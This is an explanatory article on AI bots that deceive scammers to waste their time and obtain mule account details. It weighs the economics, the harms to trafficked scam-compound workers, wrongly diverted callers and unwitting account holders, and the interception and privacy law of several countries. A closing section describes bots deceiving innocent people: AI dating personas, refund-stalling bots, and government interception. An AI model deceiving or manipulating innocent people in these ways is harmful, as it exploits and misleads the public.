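In 2023 Kaafar told Molloy that it would be "a big win" if scam bots ended up talking to defenders' bots instead of stealing from people. But scam bots can do both, because a gang can start another copy of its software whenever it finds another target.

A gang that uses bots still pays for computing, but probably not much. Suppose each side's software costs 10 to 30 cents a conversation to run. Using bots for the scammers' side of all 2.5 million of Apate's conversations would then have cost the gangs only $250,000 to $750,000, and Apate would have spent the same. At that rate, a bank would spend a dollar for every dollar it cost the scammers, which is a poor bargain.

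Wasting scammers' time could remain useful near the end of the scam. Everyone Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior specialists take over to get the money, and the researchers expect this to continue after AI has taken over the earlier stages. A bot that goes undetected until the handover would take up the time of one of the gang's few skilled people.

Account details keep more of their value when scammers use AI, because a bank can freeze a mule account whether a person or a machine disclosed it. In the model, cutting the scammer's cost per turn to a quarter raised disclosures from 21.8% of bot conversations to 36.8%, because the scammer no longer abandoned any. But the model has no penalty for losing an account, and that omission matters most here. A gang with cheap software could just as well use it to question every target for longer before naming an account.

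Automation could also limit what scammers lose when they reveal payment details to a bot. Some scambaiters told Alsyefi and colleagues that scammers were moving from mule accounts to cryptocurrency. Software can create a new wallet address for every target almost for free, so blocking one address may protect only one person. Investigators can still trace the payments to where the gang cashes out.

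Kaafar has argued that the defender has a mathematical advantage. The model gives this some support, because a scammer who screens out bots also loses real victims. If 2% of targets were bots, a red signal would still leave an 89% chance that the target was a real person, and a scammer who hung up on every red signal would lose about eight real people for each bot he avoided. But the defender's advantage is greatest when bots are too rare to hurt the scammer's income. If 60% of targets were bots, enough to make scamming unprofitable in the model, a red signal would mean a 90% chance of a bot, and he would lose one real person for every nine bots avoided.

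## Risks to innocent people, and the law

A bot that deceives scammers can also harm people who have done nothing wrong or were forced to take part. The person typing the messages may be a prisoner in a scam compound, a caller diverted to the bot may not be a scammer, and the holder of a mule account may not know that criminals are using it.

### Workers in scam compounds

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in South-East Asian scam operations. Fortune (2025) reports that some workers are trafficked and others come willingly, but compounds often refuse to let anyone leave, so some of the willing workers become prisoners too.

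Compound managers set workers' targets in money. One Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR that he had to sign an 18-month contract promising $200,000 in profit, or about $365 a day. A Thai survivor's target was $9,500 a day, and missing it could mean a fine, a beating or being sold to a harsher compound. Workers who missed monthly quotas also built up "debts" to the compound.

A Sri Lankan survivor said managers kept people in containers of water for hours for missing their monthly targets. At morning assemblies, managers often tortured members of low-performing teams in front of everyone. OHCHR interviewed only 19 survivors directly, but all of them had suffered or witnessed severe mistreatment. More than two dozen migrants also described captivity and strict quotas in NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026).

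AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. He typically chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors carrying electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, which is more than 100 an hour even if he worked 16 hours a day.

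### Could a bot get a worker punished?

A worker earns nothing from the time he spends on a bot and may miss a target because of it. But when he has 100 chats open, one bot takes up only about 1% of his attention. A bot that seems close to paying may put him in greater danger. The scammer who spent 28 days talking to CHATTERBOX's "Jason", for example, may already have told a manager to expect the money.

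The number of extra punishments bots cause depends on how the compound sets its targets. If managers always punish the worst team, bots spread evenly across the teams won't change the number of people punished. If every worker has to bring in a fixed amount, any lost income can push more workers below that amount.

In an invented example, 1,000 scam workers each need one paying victim a month and find one on average. If victims arrive at random, about 368 workers will miss this target in a given month. If bots then take up 2% of the workers' time, the number of people scammed each month falls from 1,000 to 980, and the number of workers who miss the target rises to about 375.

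No published study seems to have measured whether bots lead managers to punish workers. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that forced labourers make up much of the pig-butchering workforce, but their discussion of ethics doesn't consider how a failed conversation might harm the worker. Researchers can't see this in a transcript, but they could ask survivors whether managers punished anyone when a promising target turned out to be fake.

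The main argument for continuing is that successful scams also do terrible harm. Fortune reports that AP and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 American victims, who had each lost between several thousand dollars and $4 million. Several had considered suicide and two had attempted it. Only one victim got any money back, through a settlement with her bank.

Bots might also make compounds less profitable. Compounds have high fixed costs for housing, food, guards and managers, and rely on forced labour to make a profit, according to BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds* (2026). Lost income could therefore close the least profitable compounds, but richer ones could traffic more people to make up for the loss. OHCHR found that operations quickly replaced workers the authorities had released.

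Even when a compound closes, its workers may not be safe. Police and immigration officials have detained survivors for days or months, and some survivors have faced criminal charges at home. This makes it hard to justify wasting a compound worker's time for its own sake, particularly as Apate's bots take up too little time to threaten a profitable compound. A short conversation that obtains an account number is easier to justify, because the bank can then protect several people, but a manager might blame the worker for losing the account.

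Bots should also be able to recognise a worker asking for help. BusinessWorld describes a Pakistani man who refused to scam people and sent his targets pleas for help instead. A team leader reported him, and supervisors and guards shocked him with electric batons. A bot playing a confused grandmother might ask what the worker meant, which could alert a supervisor to the plea. It would be safer for the bot to change the subject and alert a person who can contact an anti-trafficking organisation.

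### Genuine callers

TPG has diverted nearly 590,000 calls to bots. If 2% of those were genuine, bots have answered about 11,800 calls from innocent people. The 2% is only one possible reading of TPG's accuracy figure, but even a much lower rate would affect many people.

A diverted call can expose information about both the caller and the customer. A clinic might ring to discuss a patient's test results, or a son from a borrowed phone because he has been arrested. The bot's questions, meant to keep scammers talking, could draw out more. TPG's 20-second transfer limits how much genuine callers can reveal, but only if the system recognises that they are genuine.

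The bot could limit the harm by asking only who is calling and why until the system has classified the call. If the call was genuine, the company could delete the recording and tell the caller that software had answered. TPG could also show customers a list of their diverted calls, which scammers wouldn't see. A patient waiting to hear from a clinic could then notice the mistake and ring back.

CHATTERBOX had stronger protection against this kind of mistake because a person reviewed each new contact. Spokoyny and colleagues also removed phone numbers and account names from their transcripts. Apate can't remove the same details from everything it collects, because its customers need them to block scams. Alsyefi and colleagues describe a simpler precaution used by human scambaiters, a forum that checks numbers so its members don't bait innocent people.

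### Holders of mule accounts

Satyam and colleagues note that criminals often recruit unwitting account holders through job offers and romance scams. An account holder might believe she is processing payments for an employer, or helping a boyfriend abroad who can't open an account. A bot can show that a scammer gave out her account number, but it can't show whether she knew the account was being used for a scam.

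Some account holders are prisoners in the compounds. Survivors told OHCHR that gangs had forced them to open accounts or hand over the details of existing ones. Experts warned that banks sometimes bar these people permanently. A Thai woman faced criminal charges over the activity on her accounts even after her rescue.

South-East Asian countries have agreed to a non-punishment principle, under which trafficked people shouldn't be punished for crimes their traffickers made them commit, but survivors may have to persuade a court that they qualify. Thai charities have helped 34 people arrested after leaving scam centres, and a court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of them in July 2025. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called on governments to guarantee the principle (UN Human Rights Office, *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres*, 2026).

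Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a bank that disrupts a suspected scam in good faith is protected from civil claims for up to 28 days while it investigates. The bank's action must be proportionate, and the bank must reverse it promptly if it finds no scam. These conditions give an innocent account holder some protection, but that person could still go without wages or rent money for as long as 28 days.

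A bank could often hold only new payments from strangers instead of freezing the whole account, so the customer could still receive her salary and buy food. It could then ask her how she came to receive the suspect money. If she had been deceived, it could return what remained to the victims and help her open a safe account.

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must also explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. An automated freeze would probably count. The rule doesn't require a bank to give the customer a full explanation, so she may still have to complain to the bank, and then to AFCA, to find out what happened.

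### Australian law on diverting and recording calls

Australia's main law on phone tapping, the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979, prohibits listening to or recording a communication, without the knowledge of the person making it, while it passes over a telephone system. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. A communication stops "passing over" the system once it becomes accessible to its intended recipient.

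Honeypot numbers fit this rule fairly well. The intended recipient is whoever controls the number, so the call has reached its recipient when the bot answers. Messages to a honeypot account fit even more easily, because the bot only keeps what someone sent it.

The caller in a diverted call is trying to reach a customer. TPG could argue that once the bot answers, the caller is speaking to the bot, which makes TPG or Apate the recipient. A critic could reply that the caller still meant to speak to the customer. The Act doesn't mention conversational bots, so a court might have to settle the question.

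TPG could also rely on an exception that lets telephone company employees intercept a communication if this is reasonably necessary to run the network or to identify people suspected of certain telecommunications offences. Those offences can include planning a serious fraud by phone. But the exception would have to cover Apate, as TPG's contractor, and TPG would have to show that a recorded conversation was reasonably necessary when it could have blocked the call.

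Telling callers that the company may record them would largely solve the problem of recording people without their knowledge. But this would sound strange on a supposedly private number. Some scammers would hang up, and others might find the notice an easy way to detect bots.

Laws on recording private conversations also vary by state. Victoria and Queensland generally let someone record a conversation they are part of. New South Wales normally requires the consent of every main party, with exceptions such as recording to protect a lawful interest. These laws were written for conversations between people, so it is unclear whether a company becomes a party when its software does the talking.

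The Privacy Act then limits what a company may do with the recording. The company must collect personal information by lawful and fair means, and must normally tell people it is doing so. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces the Act, advises that secret collection is usually unfair but may be fair as part of a fraud investigation. This guidance helps Apate, although it wasn't written about bots that answer other people's calls.

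Preventing fraud is also a weaker justification once the system identifies a caller as genuine. A nurse's call may contain health information, which organisations normally need consent to collect. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if these were intentional or reckless. One accidental diversion probably wouldn't qualify, though a company that ignored repeated mistakes would be at greater risk of being sued.

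ACMA registered an industry code in 2020 that requires telephone companies, including TPG, to trace and block scam calls. That duty doesn't in itself permit TPG to answer and record the calls.

### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a person may generally record their own calls without telling the other party. O2 could rely on this fairly easily for Daisy, which answered planted numbers. A diverted call raises the same question as in Australia about who the intended recipient is. If it is the customer, intercepting the call lawfully normally requires both parties' consent or another legal ground. One such ground lets telephone companies intercept calls for purposes connected with running their service, and they could argue that this includes fighting fraud.

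British data protection law also recognises preventing crime as a legitimate reason to use personal data. Organisations normally have to tell people that they are collecting their data, but not if this would undermine the investigation. Telling a scammer would undermine it, but it is hard to see why a company shouldn't tell a genuine caller after the transfer, when doing so wouldn't harm the investigation.

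In the United States, federal law usually requires only one party to consent to a recording. About a dozen states are stricter. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent, and people recorded without their consent can sue for $5,000 per violation. This could become very expensive if a filter diverted thousands of genuine callers to a bot that recorded them.

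A California case also shows why a telephone company's contract with its bot supplier matters. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let a lawsuit continue over an AI tool that analysed people's calls to other companies. The judge reasoned that Google might count as an outside eavesdropper because it was capable of using the calls to improve its own products. A bot that answers calls differs from a tool that listens in on them, but a supplier that trains its models on recordings would face a similar argument.

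Laws on AI that pretends to be human mostly target uses other than wasting scammers' time. California bans bots from misleading people online about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot that pretends to be a customer does neither. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling doesn't apply to bots that answer scammers' calls, but it could affect voice bots that call scammers first.

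Britain's interception and data protection laws contain no general rule that a bot must identify itself as AI. The European Union's AI Act has such a rule, which was due to apply from August 2026. The rule exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crimes, provided there are safeguards for other people. Mobileum will need to consider the rule if it offers diversion to European operators, because a private company's contract with a bank isn't obviously a legal authorisation.

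### Is it right to deceive a scammer?

One scambaiter told Alsyefi and colleagues, "Ethically, I see zero issues. These people are thieves, simple." The scammer has usually made contact first and is trying to steal from someone. The bot takes no money from the scammer, who can avoid being deceived by giving up scamming.

Spokoyny and colleagues give a more careful defence. They accept that scammers haven't consented to being studied, but argue that the public benefit outweighs the deception. Their university's ethics board agreed, waived the usual consent requirement and judged the risk minimal.

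That approval doesn't extend to a commercial service. The researchers deliberately avoided identifying individual scammers, which is partly why they expected no direct injury to the scammers. Apate's customers want account numbers so that they can freeze accounts, which will hurt somebody if the bot or the bank makes a mistake.

Apate's work also resembles undercover policing, although Apate is a private company that earns money from the results. Police deception isn't always well supervised either, but a suspect who goes to court can usually challenge the evidence. Someone whose bank freezes her account because of a bot's conversation may never learn that the conversation took place.

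The deception seems easiest to justify when a scammer calls a honeypot number, the bot asks for account details, and somebody checks the account before freezing it. It is harder to justify when a bot approaches a stranger in an investment group, because that person may be a victim. It is probably hardest to justify when a bot keeps a suspected scam compound worker talking for weeks without seeking any useful information.

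### Turning the technology on the public

Others already use bots to keep innocent people talking for profit. *AI has officially entered the dating scam business* (El Khyat, 2026) describes a network of dating apps that filled its profiles with AI personas. Users bought virtual coins to keep talking to people who didn't exist. Like a scambaiting bot, each persona had to seem interested and give the user a reason to reply.

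Call diversion could harm people without taking money from them. A company could send customers who wanted a refund to a friendly bot that kept saying it had lost their paperwork. A government could intercept calls meant for a journalist or lawyer, record what the callers said and leave them thinking they had reached the person they called. Bots that make first contact could befriend members of a protest group as easily as members of a fake investment group.

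A telephone company's contract with its bot supplier can forbid these uses, but people outside the two companies wouldn't know if somebody broke the rules. An independent auditor could listen to a random sample of the bot's calls and check why the filter diverted each one. The auditor would need the telephone company's records as well as the supplier's, because a bot's transcript doesn't show who decided to divert the call.
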